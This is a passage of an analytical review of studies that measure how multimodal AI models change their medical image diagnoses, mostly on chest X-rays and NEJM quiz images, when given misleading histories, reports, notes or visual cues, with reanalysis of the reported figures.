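Like any switch rate, the drop from 100% exaggerates the colleague's influence. Some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses, and the model would have gotten some of those wrong in a neutral second run too.

An abdominal X-ray from the 2023 version shows how easily GPT-4V's answer could change, even when no prompt suggested one. From the image alone, it attributed the findings to chronic laxative use. When it also had the quiz's question, which asked only what accounted for the findings, it switched to the correct answer, swallowed heavy metal. When told to think step by step, it went back to laxatives.

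A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that GPT-4V Turbo either recognized an image or guessed evenly among the five options. To get 348 of 945 right, it would have recognized about 199 images and guessed about 149 others correctly. On a neutral second run it would keep the 199, guess again on the 149, and get about 30 of those right. The table compares that estimate with what happened when the colleague spoke up (figures are rounded):

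| Answer | Neutral second run, estimated | With the colleague's suggestion, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% | 27% |
| The particular wrong option the colleague suggested | 9% | 68% |
| Any other wrong option | 26% | 5% |

By this estimate, the loss of lucky guesses accounts for about 34 of the 73 points by which accuracy fell with the colleague's suggestion, and about 34 of the 93 points with the vignette. It accounts for very little of the agreement with the colleague, because fresh guesses would have scattered across the wrong options, but the answers clustered on the one the colleague suggested.

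If the model couldn't read an image in the first place, a colleague's suggestion didn't override a correct reading. The same estimate can exclude those cases, leaving the 199 images the model is estimated to have truly recognized. With the colleague's suggestion, the model answered about 94 of the 348 cases correctly, averaged over the four suggestions. Even if all 94 were images it had truly recognized, it lost the other 105 of the 199, or 53%. With the vignette, it kept at most 24 and lost at least 88%. On these assumptions, the model lost most of its genuine readings in both conditions.

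These assumptions are crude. A model often knows enough to rule out some options but not enough to pick the right one, and Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-4V's answers often moved back and forth between two options. In the most extreme case, if all 348 correct answers had come from a coin toss between two candidates, a neutral second run would leave 50% correct, which is still far above 27%. Selection can therefore explain a good part of the fall, but not all of it.

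A model can also choose the correct answer despite misreading the image. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, asked physicians to check GPT-4V's explanations on 207 quiz items. The model's description of the image was flawed in 27.2% of the items it answered correctly. It had the question's text as well as the image in that test, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to the 348 cases, but some of the correct answers in those cases probably came from a misread image too.

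#### The listed options

It is harder to say how much the multiple-choice format contributed. The colleague's disease was always on the list, so the model could simply choose it, but it couldn't give an answer such as "the image doesn't fit this history". In free text, it might have named both diseases or described the finding correctly before deferring to the colleague. Either reply would have given a doctor a chance to notice the conflict.

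Answer options also make questions easier. In *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology*, ChatGPT-5.1 answered 84.9% of questions correctly when it chose from a list and 67.8% when it wrote its own answer. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, the list raised its score by about 17 points. But a benefit like that mainly adds lucky answers to the 348, and the guessing estimate already allows for those, so the 17 points shouldn't also be subtracted from the colleague's effect.

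Adding an option to decline to answer might not have helped much either. When Gu and colleagues withheld the image and replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5 didn't default to it. Its accuracy rose by about 5 points, apparently because "Unknown" was easy to eliminate.

The format may understate the danger in one respect, because Buckley et al. had the colleague suggest every wrong option in turn, including any that a competent reader would dismiss at once. A real colleague's mistakes would usually be more plausible. Nobody has repeated the experiment on the same cases with free-text answers, so how far these points offset one another is unknown.

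#### Skin photographs and X-rays

Most of the quiz images aren't radiological. Of the 764 that an earlier project labeled by type, 311 showed skin and 219 (29%) were radiological. Buckley and colleagues report the misleading-text results for all images together.

Suppose that 29% of the 348 cases were radiological as well. With the colleague's suggestion, the model was wrong 73% of the time, and non-radiological cases, the other 71%, could account for almost all of that. The colleague experiment therefore doesn't establish a large effect on X-rays and scans, though one seems likely. The vignette experiment is stronger evidence, because the model was wrong on 93% of cases. Even if it got every non-radiological case wrong, it must also have been wrong on at least 76% of the radiological ones. If only a fifth of the cases were radiological, the minimum would be 66%.

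Even these radiological images differ from what a radiologist ordinarily sees. The journal picks cases because they are unusual or instructive, and readers see a single image where a radiologist would scroll through a whole scan. The quiz contains few or no normal images, so it can't show how often a false suggestion makes a model report disease in a healthy patient.

### More text, higher scores

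The same reliance on text raises accuracy when the text is true. Buckley and colleagues sorted the questions into ten equal groups by word count. GPT-4V Turbo's accuracy rose by a relative 10.2% with each step up in question length, for example from 40% to about 44%. The other three models' gains ranged from 8.9% per step for Gemini Pro 1.0 to 11.8% for LLaVA-Med-v1.5. A 10.2% gain compounded over nine steps would make accuracy on the longest questions about 2.4 times that on the shortest.

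On the cases with the shortest text, GPT-4V Turbo did no better with the text than with the image alone, and worse than the people who took the quiz. It overtook them after the third group. On the cases with the longest text, it did as well from the text alone as from the text and image together. The pattern also appeared in 69 much longer cases from the journal's published case conferences, where adding images to the text either had no effect or made the model's diagnoses worse.

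Word count is only a stand-in for information, and longer questions differ from shorter ones in other ways. For instance, recent quiz items tend to have more text. A cleaner test compares accuracy on the same image with and without the text. Sheng, Shen and colleagues ran this test on 272 items in *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and ByteDance's Doubao. Adding the text raised the models' accuracy by 28 to 42 percentage points, and the best model reached 89.0%. This makes it hard to attribute the trend to differences between the items.

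### Who the human respondents were

Human accuracy, by contrast, stayed flat as the questions got longer. The human respondents always had both the image and the text, so this result compares different questions, not the same questions with and without text. It therefore can't show that people look at the image while models read the text. If the journal tends to supply longer descriptions for harder images, the text may have helped people just enough to offset the difficulty. Buckley and colleagues note that radiologists and pathologists use written information to improve their diagnoses.

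Sheng and colleagues call the respondents physicians, but anyone can take the quiz on the journal's website without logging in, so the site can't verify their profession. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues counted more than 85 million responses to 945 items, but these didn't necessarily all come from different people. NEJM markets an app version of the quiz to medical professionals and invites them to keep trying until they get the answer right.

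On average, 49.4% of responses to an item were correct, but the most popular answer was correct for 90.8% of items. Sheng and colleagues reported an accuracy of only 46.7% for the physicians' "majority vote" on their 272 items because they counted the vote as correct only when at least half of all responses were correct. Their finding that the best models beat that vote by more than 40 percentage points depends on this strict definition.

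Physicians in their own fields do much better than the website's visitors. In the study by Jin and colleagues, nine physicians each answered the items from one field. Together they got 77.8% right from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. GPT-4V scored 81.6% on the same items, and a senior medical student scored 61.4%. The physicians' fields included dermatology, cardiology and neurology, but not radiology.

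## Chest X-rays paired with another patient's history

Most of the quiz images weren't radiological, and few if any were normal. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) instead used 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of hospital films with their reports. Half were normal, and half showed exactly one of five conditions: pleural effusion, atelectasis, consolidation, an enlarged heart or edema (fluid in the lung tissue). Each film came with text, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether the film was abnormal. In the main test, the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, so a normal film might be paired with text describing an effusion.

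### Two swaps and one result

Restrepo and colleagues gave eight models the film and its own text, each of these alone, and pairs in which they had swapped the text or the film. The table shows four of the models, with accuracy in percent:

| Model | Text alone | Image alone | Both, matching | Text swapped | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 67 | 83 | 18 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 68 | 83 | 17 | 82 |
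| Qwen2-VL | 80 | 50 | 81 | 20 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78 | 50 | 78 | 20 | 78 |

Swapping the text lowered GPT-5's score from 83% to 18%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while swapping the image lowered it by one percentage point. With swapped text, all eight models, including two trained on medical data, fell to between 17% and 34%.

The last two columns measure nearly the same thing, because either swap pairs a film from one group with text from the other. The correct answer after a text swap is the one that fits the film, but after an image swap Restrepo and colleagues still count the original diagnosis as correct, and that now fits only the text. GPT-5's 82% therefore means that it agreed with the text on 82% of these pairs and with the film on the other 18%, which is also its figure in the previous column. In this experiment, the four models followed the text about four times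 in five when it contradicted the film.

Restrepo and colleagues also report flip rates of 61.9% for GPT-5 and 66.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, defined as the share of correct answers that became wrong. GPT-5's rate can't fit that definition, because its accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, which means at least 78% of its correct answers became wrong. The group's earlier paper, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), divided the number of flips by all cases. The 2026 paper probably did the same, although GPT-5's rate would still be slightly too low.

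Neither version is a switch rate as used so far, because the models started with matching text. The image-only scores do give a minimum switch rate. GPT-5 dropped from 67% with the film alone to 18% with the wrong text, so it lost at least 73% of its correct readings. Many of those readings were lucky guesses, since there were only two possible answers. If GPT-5 recognized some films and guessed at random on the rest, it recognized 34% of all the films and still lost at least 47% of those.

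### A history or a report?

How bad this is depends on what the text contained, which the methods section describes inconsistently, first as a report of the radiological findings and their interpretation, and a few lines later as "clinical indication/history text". Unlike a history, which exists before anyone looks at the film, a report is a radiologist's account of what the film shows. The 2025 paper used the same swap on MIMIC-CXR and states that the text was the report, so the 2026 paper's text probably came from reports too, at least in part.

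A report would reveal the answer because it states the finding and is also the source of the label. The labels come from CheXpert, a program that extracts the findings mentioned in each report. If a report describes a small effusion, CheXpert labels the film as showing an effusion, and a model given the same sentence can reach that label without the film.

Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design*, measured how much reports reveal about the findings. They trained simple classifiers on 15,000 examinations from another collection, where a similar program had extracted labels for the same five findings from the reports. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random case with the finding above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance. Classifiers given the reason for the examination scored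 0.749, and those given the full report scored 0.979. The score stayed above 0.973 when they removed the names of the findings, their synonyms and related phrases from the report. Classifiers given two images and no text scored only 0.694, though the network that processed the images had been trained on everyday photographs.

Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUC of 0.749 corresponds to about 68% accuracy on a balanced set, and 0.979 to about 92%. GPT-5's 83% from text alone is higher than expected from ordinary histories and lower than expected from complete reports. But the datasets differ, and GPT-5 reads text much better than a simple classifier does, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of text it was given. Some records in the 2025 experiment were inconclusive, which may also have lowered the score.

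If the text was a report, it gave a radiologist's reading of a different film, and a model that followed it was closer to deferring to a specialist than to being misled by a history. The answer key may also have been wrong for some films. In a study by Lee and colleagues, who rewrote notes to suggest a chosen wrong finding, a radiologist checked 240 MIMIC-CXR films and overruled the program's label in 26 (10.8%). That task had twelve labels, so errors about whether a film is normal are probably rarer.

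### How close a model gets without the image

A model can score fairly well from the question alone, without an image, a history or a report. In the first version of their audit, from June 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues gave nine systems 2,575 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The best, Gemma-4-26B, scored 66.2%, and GPT-5 scored 64.7%. MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model that received only the question, scored 60.1%. On the questions that both it and Gemma answered, Gemma led by just 5.7 points.

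The text-only model could rely only on how common each finding is and any slant in the questions, and in one set every finding was present. A revised version of the audit reports balanced accuracy, and on questions about findings in ordinary MIMIC-CXR films the text-only model scored 49.5%, which is chance level. Every system that used the image beat it by 9 to 17 points. The gap in plain accuracy also grew, to 13.5 points (68.8% for Gemma against 55.3% for the text-only model), on a slightly different set of questions. The earlier 5.7-point gap is therefore more a warning about accuracy scores than a measure of how much the image helps.

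In the swap experiment, by contrast, the text described a particular patient and was so informative that adding the X-ray did not make GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro more accurate than they were with the text alone.

### Irrelevant reports and reworded prompts

Hospital software increasingly retrieves old records and adds them to a model's input automatically. Restrepo and colleagues imitated this by placing up to five earlier reports, all written by GPT-5, before the current X-ray and its accompanying text. The reports covered a brain MRI, a CT of the abdomen and pelvis, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. If the current X-ray was abnormal, every earlier report was normal, and vice versa.

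GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% with no earlier reports to 84% with five, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 86% to 85%. Fewer than 3% of their correct answers became wrong. Accuracy fell more for the weaker models, from 85% to 71% for MedGemma-1.5, from 79% to 66% for LLaVA-1.5, and from 70% to as low as 53% for Janus-Pro. The original MedGemma lost only four points, so medical training explains neither the larger drops nor the smaller ones.

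In Restrepo and colleagues' results, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro clearly gave more weight to a current report or history than to an old report on a knee. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative. But the results are little evidence of whether the models used the X-ray, because the patient's own text was still in the input and a model could stay correct by reading only that.

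The weaker models' losses are harder to interpret. The earlier chest X-ray is relevant, because a normal chest a few months ago is some evidence about the chest today. Every added report also contradicted the current diagnosis, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the word "normal" from the effect of a longer input. Adding equally long reports that agreed with the current diagnosis would have helped separate them.

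The third experiment phrased the request as a plain question, as instructions to an assistant, as a formal consultation request and as a checklist. Fleiss' kappa measures how well the four answers agree, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the swap experiment, it was 0.80 for Qwen2-VL, 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.75 for GPT-5, but only 0.39 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.05 for Janus-Pro. With the earlier reports added, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached about 0.95, but this isn't necessarily an improvement because the prompts differed between the two experiments.

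High agreement also doesn't show that a model is using the X-ray. A model that always follows the text will give the same answer however the request is worded, as long as it interprets the text correctly. Qwen2-VL was the most consistent model in the swap experiment, but it scored 50% from the image alone.

### Why following the text can be reasonable

There is a good defence of these models. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% of the time from the film. Suppose that its errors from the two sources are independent, and that 1,000 patients arrive with their own text:

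| | Film read correctly | Film read wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Text points to the right answer | 556 | 274 |
| Text points to the wrong answer | 114 | 56 |

The two sources disagree in 388 cases. The text is right in 274 of these and the film in 114, so the odds in favor of the text are

$$\frac{0.83 \times 0.33}{0.17 \times 0.67} \approx 2.4$$

A model that always follows the text gets 830 patients right, and one that always follows its reading of the film gets 670. If each source gives only a yes or no, no rule for combining them gets more than 830 right. GPT-5 scored 83% with both the film and the text. After the swap, a model that always followed the text would score 17%. GPT-5 scored 18% and Gemini 3 Pro 17%. On this view, the two models did what had worked best on ordinary patients, and the experimenters had designed the swap to make that approach fail.

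MedGemma let the X-ray influence its answers more. This hurt when the text was right, lowering its score from 81% with text alone to 76% with the matching X-ray added. When the text was swapped for another patient's, the X-ray helped a little, and MedGemma scored 28%, better than a model that ignored the X-ray would have done.

The assumption of independence doesn't matter much. Some patients are probably hard to diagnose from either source, so the errors would tend to coincide. This improves the odds for the text, because each shared error removes one case from both kinds of disagreement. If both sources were wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases instead of 56, the odds would be 230 to 70, or about 3.3 to 1. Even if they were never wrong together, the odds would still favor the text by 1.9 to 1.

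An occasional mix-up of patients would not change the best policy either. If a share $m$ of patients arrived with text pointing to the opposite diagnosis, as in the experiment, the text would be right with probability $0.83 - 0.66m$. That probability falls to the film's 67% only when $m$ reaches about 24%, which is far more than an occasional mix-up.

The defence is much weaker if the 83% came from reports. When a model reads a new film, there is usually no report yet, only a history. If a history is right about 68% of the time, as the rough conversion of Shahid and Iqbal's figure suggests, the odds fall to about 1.05 to 1. There is then hardly any reason for the model to prefer the text, even if it learned to do so because reports are reliable.

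### Whether a clearer image wins

The odds of 2.4 to 1 are also an average over all the films, and a good reader wouldn't apply them to each one, because some films are ambiguous and others show an effusion that fills half the chest. If the text is right 83% of the time, the odds in its favour are 4.9 to 1, and a reader should follow the film whenever the film alone makes them more than 83% sure. A reader who is 95% sure from the film, for example, has odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. The defence is therefore best tested by checking whether switching becomes rarer as the image becomes clearer.

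Restrepo and colleagues didn't sort their films by clarity, but their scores suggest that GPT-5 failed to use some films it could read. Suppose, as estimated earlier, that it recognized 34% of the films and guessed on the rest. If it had relied on the film when it recognized it and on the text otherwise, it would have scored about 89% with matching text and 45% with swapped text. It actually scored 83% and 18%. At the other extreme, GPT-5 might have been exactly 67% sure of every film, in which case it could have done no better than to follow the text every time. The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes.

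This doesn't apply to Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which scored 50% from the image alone. For them, there may have been no clear films, and the text was the only useful information they had. This may also partly explain why telling the models to prioritize the image over the report made no meaningful difference. That instruction can't help a model that can't read the film, although it should have helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at least a little.

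Outside medicine, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, showed six open-weight models pictures of colored shapes with text that named a different color. They made the pictures harder by shrinking or partly covering the shape, and the text harder by giving the color indirectly, for example as that of a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured difficulty by how uncertain each model was when given only the picture or only the text. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as the picture became easier relative to the text. When the two were equally easy, the Qwen models leaned toward the picture, while the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned toward the text.

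Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, did something similar with 2,765 documents, photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred the images, replaced words in the text at random, and found that four small open-weight models moved toward whichever source they had left intact. A simple formula predicted most of the movement:

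$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the text's answer instead of the image's. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from text and image, each measured by showing the model only that source, and $\pi_0$ is the model's leaning before it receives either. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ show whether the model overweights one source. In the chest X-ray example, both weights are 1 and there is no prior leaning. The text contributes 1.59 and the film −0.71, and their sum of 0.88 corresponds to odds of 2.4 to 1 in favor of the text's answer.

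Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then predicted cases with both sources degraded. The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. With clean inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, as expected when a passage states the answer and an image has to be interpreted. Qwen3.5-4B gave image evidence more weight than text evidence, but on real-world scenes it still leaned toward the text because the text evidence was so much stronger. The fact that a model often follows text therefore doesn't prove that it is biased toward text.

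In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), Qwen3's accuracy from the image alone declined gradually as the image got worse, but when the text conflicted with the image, its answers shifted sharply from following the image to following the text. A small loss of image evidence can reverse the model's choice when the image and text have nearly equal influence. For a radiologist, this would mean that a slightly poorer film could suddenly make the model much easier to mislead.

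All this supports the defence, but the tests used everyday or artificial images and mostly small models. A model's confidence may match its accuracy well when it identifies a red square but poorly when it identifies an effusion. The 2025 experiment by Restrepo and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this, since the models were often confident in the wrong answer when the text was swapped.

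The nearest evidence from chest X-rays comes from Lotfinia and colleagues, who covered the part of the film where radiologists had marked a finding and counted how many correct answers changed. With Gemma-4-26B, 72.1% of correct answers changed on films taken from back to front, the standard view for patients who can stand. Only 21.0% changed on films taken from front to back, which are often taken at the bedside with a portable machine and are usually less clear. Two other models showed differences in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. Gemma's answers may therefore depend more on the image when the image is good. However, the two groups of films had different mixes of findings, which could explain some of the gap, and none of the films came with misleading text.

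## Chest X-rays with rewritten notes and prior reports

Restrepo and colleagues swapped one patient's text for another's, which changed everything in the text at once. Lee and colleagues made a smaller change in their benchmark, MC-CXR, by rewriting each patient's own text to point to one particular wrong finding. They also tested a true version of each kind of context, to see how often models abandon a correct answer when the context isn't meant to mislead them. Developers are already building systems that use such context. Harrison.Rad 1.5, for example, drafts reports from images, earlier studies and the clinical history, although according to its technical report, no regulator has cleared it for clinical use.

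### How Lee and colleagues built a case

The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, which holds 377,110 images according to PhysioNet's *MIMIC-CXR Database* (2024). Lee and colleagues considered only frontal X-rays from patients who had an earlier frontal X-ray, with usable reports for both. They also required the collection's labeling program to have found either one definite abnormality or none. They ended up with 240 cases from 233 patients.

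Suppose the current film shows a small effusion on the left. A radiologist confirms that "pleural effusion" is the right label, then picks one wrong finding that is plausible for this patient but absent from the current report, such as atelectasis. Every misleading version of the case suggests atelectasis, so the researchers can check whether a model's error matches it.

The radiologist next changes the finding in three texts. In the indication, which gives the reason for the examination, "follow-up of left effusion" becomes "follow-up of left atelectasis". In the prior report, which describes the patient's earlier film, "small left effusion, unchanged, no pneumothorax" becomes "small area of left atelectasis, unchanged, no pneumothorax". The third text is the preliminary note, a short draft reading of the current film. The radiologist keeps the side, the severity, the wording about time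 and the findings ruled out the same.

There are also two visual cues. One is an earlier film from a different patient with similar demographics, taken from the same view, whose labels include atelectasis but not effusion. The other is an arrow on the current film, like those radiologists add in hospital viewing software, pointing away from the effusion. The true counterparts are the patient's own indication, prior report and earlier film, a note based on the current report, and an arrow pointing at the effusion. Including the film with no cues, a case can have up to 11 versions. Arrows didn't suit every case, so there are 2,522 versions in total.

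In each version, the model gets the film with at most one piece of context and must answer with only the letter of one of twelve labels, including "No Finding". Lee and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, two of them medical, and three commercial ones (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They queried the commercial models in May 2026 with minimal reasoning.

### True and misleading versions of the same context

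The table gives averages across the ten models. The first two columns are switch rates, so they cover only films that a model labeled correctly without context. The last column is the share of switches under misleading context in which the model chose the suggested finding.

| Context | Switched, true version | Switched, misleading version | Misleading switches that match the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
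| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Prior report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier film | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Preliminary notes had the largest effect. Models abandoned 13.3% of their correct answers when the note was true and 78.1% when it was misleading, although the two notes had the same role in the prompt and differed mainly in the finding they named. The true note confirmed the right answer, so it probably caused less switching than a neutral note would have. The 65-point gap therefore somewhat overstates the harm done by the false finding.

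The film still affected the models' answers. Among films they had first read correctly, the models gave the true finding on about 87% when the note was true and the false finding on about two thirds when it was misleading. If the models had only copied the note, the two figures should be about the same, assuming both notes named their finding equally clearly.

A sensible reader would also give the preliminary note the most weight, the prior report less and the indication the least. A preliminary note is a reading of the film in question, so a false one contradicts the film directly. A prior report describes an older film, and a patient can have atelectasis in March and an effusion in May without either report being wrong. An indication only explains why the examination was ordered. But a sensible reader would not abandon six in ten correct readings because of an old report. Lee and colleagues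 caution that they didn't vary formality, authority or assertiveness separately, so any of these could explain the order.

Models may rely on prior reports because old reports predict new ones well. In *BrainDiff*, Patel and Liu (2026) trained a model to compare a patient's new brain MRI with an earlier one, given both scans and the earlier report. It scored 0.38 on a measure of how well its report's findings matched those in the reference report. With the scans blanked out and only the earlier report left, it still scored 0.32. Nearly half of the patients in their data had no change between scans, so repeating the old findings is often correct. But repeating them fails for patients whose condition has changed, and these are the patients a follow-up scan is mainly meant to find.

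The evidence on indications is weaker. Misleading indications caused only 14 points more switching than true ones. Accuracy on all 240 films, including those the models first got wrong, barely moved for some of the better models:

| Model | Film alone | True note | Misleading indication | Misleading prior report | Misleading note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 70.8% | 27.9% | 15.4% | 10.8% |
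| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 68.8% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 10.4% |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 35.8% | 58.8% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 8.3% | 58.3% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.3% |

NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a small model that Nvidia built for chest X-rays, did best with all three misleading texts. It also gained less from the true note than any other model tested, 23 points compared with 40 for GPT-5.5. It seems to give text less weight whether the text is true or false, which is safer when notes are unreliable but means it makes less use of accurate ones. MedGemma-1.5, the other medical model, fell from 31.7% to 12.1% with misleading notes, so medical training alone doesn't protect much against them.

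Some switches after true context may have happened because the context didn't point clearly to the finding on the current film. A true indication such as "shortness of breath" fits many findings, and a true prior report may describe something that has since cleared up. The true indications, prior reports and earlier films were authentic records, except for two indications that the researchers had to reconstruct, but nobody checked that each one implied the current finding. Unclear context can't explain why an arrow pointing straight at the abnormality caused switches in 42.4% of cases.

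### Direction and instability

A switch rate alone doesn't show that a model followed the context. Misleading prior reports and misplaced arrows caused almost the same amount of switching, 60.9% and 61.7%. But about 65% of the wrong answers after the prior reports named the suggested finding, compared with only 16.5% after the arrows, where the new answers were spread over several labels. This suggests that the prior reports steered the models toward a particular finding and didn't just make their answers less consistent.

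Lee and colleagues pooled the switched answers of all ten models. The new answer matched the suggestion in 713 of 956 switches (74.6%) after misleading text, compared with 78 of 443 (17.6%) after misleading visual cues. The difference was 57.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 50.9 to 62.8) and was in the same direction for every model. The preliminary notes don't explain all of it, because 65.3% of switches still matched when the other two texts were pooled without them.

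The 17.6% for visual cues is about twice what random switching would give, but it isn't good evidence that the cues made models favor the suggested finding. The radiologist chose plausible wrong findings, and a model that merely became less certain would pick a plausible label more often than an absurd one. The right baseline would be how often models name that finding when they misread the film alone, which Lee and colleagues don't report.

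### How much of the switching was guessing

The models did poorly when given only the film. They got between 8.3% and 35.8% right, and guessing gets 8.3%. This is partly because the labels overlap. "Pneumonia", "consolidation" and "lung opacity" are separate options, although pneumonia often appears on a film as consolidation, and consolidation is one kind of opacity. A model could detect the abnormality and still choose the wrong option.

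Each model's switch rate covers only the films it answered correctly. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision has 20 of these, so one film moves its rate by five points, while NV-Reason has 86. The averages give every model equal weight. Weighting all 570 correct answers across the ten models equally instead lowers the switch rate for misleading notes slightly, to about 75%.

Guessing matters more. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-5.5, that each model either recognized a film or picked evenly among the twelve labels. About 166 of the 570 correct answers would then be lucky guesses. If any change to the input made the models guess again on those films, their average switch rate would be about 36% even if nothing misled them. That is as high as the rate for another patient's earlier film (35.7%) and higher than the average for true context (28.8%). The real background rate is probably lower, because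 a model that can't read a film tends to repeat the same label instead of guessing evenly. Still, guessing could explain most of the switching in these two results, and the difference between 31.3% and 45.6% for indications is a better measure of the harm than 45.6% alone.

The result for notes holds up much better. Misleading notes turned 428 of the 570 correct answers wrong. Even if these included all 166 lucky guesses, the notes still changed 262 of the other 404 correct answers, or 65%. Of the 428 wrong answers, 368 gave the finding the notes suggested, which would rarely happen if the models were just guessing again. Lee and colleagues also repeated the comparison between text and visual cues using only models with at least 20% accuracy from the film alone, which excluded Llama and two others. The gap was almost unchanged, at 55.9 points.

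The answer key rests mainly on one radiologist, who confirmed the true findings, chose the wrong ones and wrote or checked the texts. A second radiologist reviewed 51 of the cases without seeing the models' answers:

| Statement about the case | Confirmed | Unsure | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true finding is right | 43 | 6 | 2 |
| The wrong finding is plausible | 31 | 16 | 4 |
| The rewritten indication implies the wrong finding | 51 | 0 | 0 |
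| The rewritten prior report implies the wrong finding | 51 | 0 | 0 |

So the texts did suggest the intended findings. But the second radiologist didn't fully confirm the true finding in 8 of the 51 cases, and a model that follows the note on films like those may not be clearly wrong. On the other hand, if the suggested finding was implausible for the patient, the model's error is harder to excuse, because a careful reader should have found that finding easier to reject.

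The models had to pick from a list and could not abstain, as in the quiz experiment by Buckley and colleagues. A reply that the note didn't match the film counted as an error, so the switch rates measure only which answers models choose when forced to pick one.

Newer models may do better. *Sage-Med* reports an average of 71.49% for GPT-6.2 Sol on 45 public medical benchmarks, and 61.47% for GPT-5.4 on 44 of them. Longer reasoning would probably not have helped the models in MC-CXR read the films, since reasoning models in *Sage-Med* averaged 48.09% on 22 benchmarks of image perception and other models averaged 47.55%. Neither paper tests whether reasoning would have helped the models notice a conflict between the film and the text.

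### Whether the visual cues were simply weaker

The text and image cues in MC-CXR weren't equally strong, so its results don't establish that misleading text steers models while misleading images only confuse them. A rewritten report names atelectasis, whereas an arrow only marks a location. A model could follow the arrow to the wrong part of the lung and still have no reason to choose atelectasis over ten other wrong labels.

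The other patient's film has a similar problem. With no other information, the ten models identified the finding on an average of 24% of the current films. If they read the other patient's film about as well, a model that relied entirely on it would give the suggested finding only about a quarter of the time, which is not far above the observed 18.0%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured how recognizable the suggested finding was from the visual cues alone. Barua and colleagues, working outside medicine, did measure each source alone and found that the text was the stronger evidence. A fair test of whether models favor text would need text and images that provide equally strong evidence.

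*Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025) gives an example in which a mark drawn on a normal image led a model to report an abnormality. In *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) tested a correct mark together with a false sentence. They gave FundusExpert-1B, a small model for eye images, 100 photographs of the retina that showed either bleeding or drusen, which are yellow deposits, and asked which was present. The model got 58% right unaided and 75% when an outline marked the lesion. Adding a sentence that named the wrong condition lowered this to 46%, and also asking the model to describe the lesions step by step before answering lowered it to 36%. The sentence had a stronger effect than the outline, but again the outline showed only where to look, while the sentence gave a diagnosis.

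Tests of newer models provide stronger evidence that images can mislead in a particular direction. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 40 real chest X-rays with two AI-generated photographs of the same imaginary patient. One photograph showed a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested. The other showed something similar but unrelated and usually harmless, such as acne instead of chickenpox. The models described both images in their own words, and another language model checked the descriptions of the photographs for significant findings that weren't there.

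Adding the X-ray raised the share of unrelated photographs on which GPT-6 Astra invented a finding from 37.5% to 57.5%. Claude Fable 5.1's share rose from 25% to 45%, and Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 35% to 45%, though Gemini's increase could be chance. The invented findings tended to fit the X-ray. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain, a harmless birthmark, when it had only the photograph, but called it a bruise when it also had an X-ray that suggested an injury. Claude Fable 5.1 reported vesicles on a patient with acne only when it also had an X-ray compatible with chickenpox pneumonia.

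The same X-rays reduced errors on the photographs that did match them, so a second image isn't disruptive in itself. GPT-6 Astra made an error on 15% of those photographs alone and on 2.5% with the X-ray. However, the experiment is small, and a rise of 20 points is a net change of only eight photographs. Banerjee and colleagues also judged the direction of the errors by reading examples, not by counting how many fitted the X-ray. Because the X-ray was the misleading context here, the results don't show how often a photograph or an earlier X-ray would distort the reading of an X-ray. Still, an image that suggests a specific disease can apparently push a model's answers toward that disease, as text does, and not just make them more random.

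### A prompt about conflicting evidence

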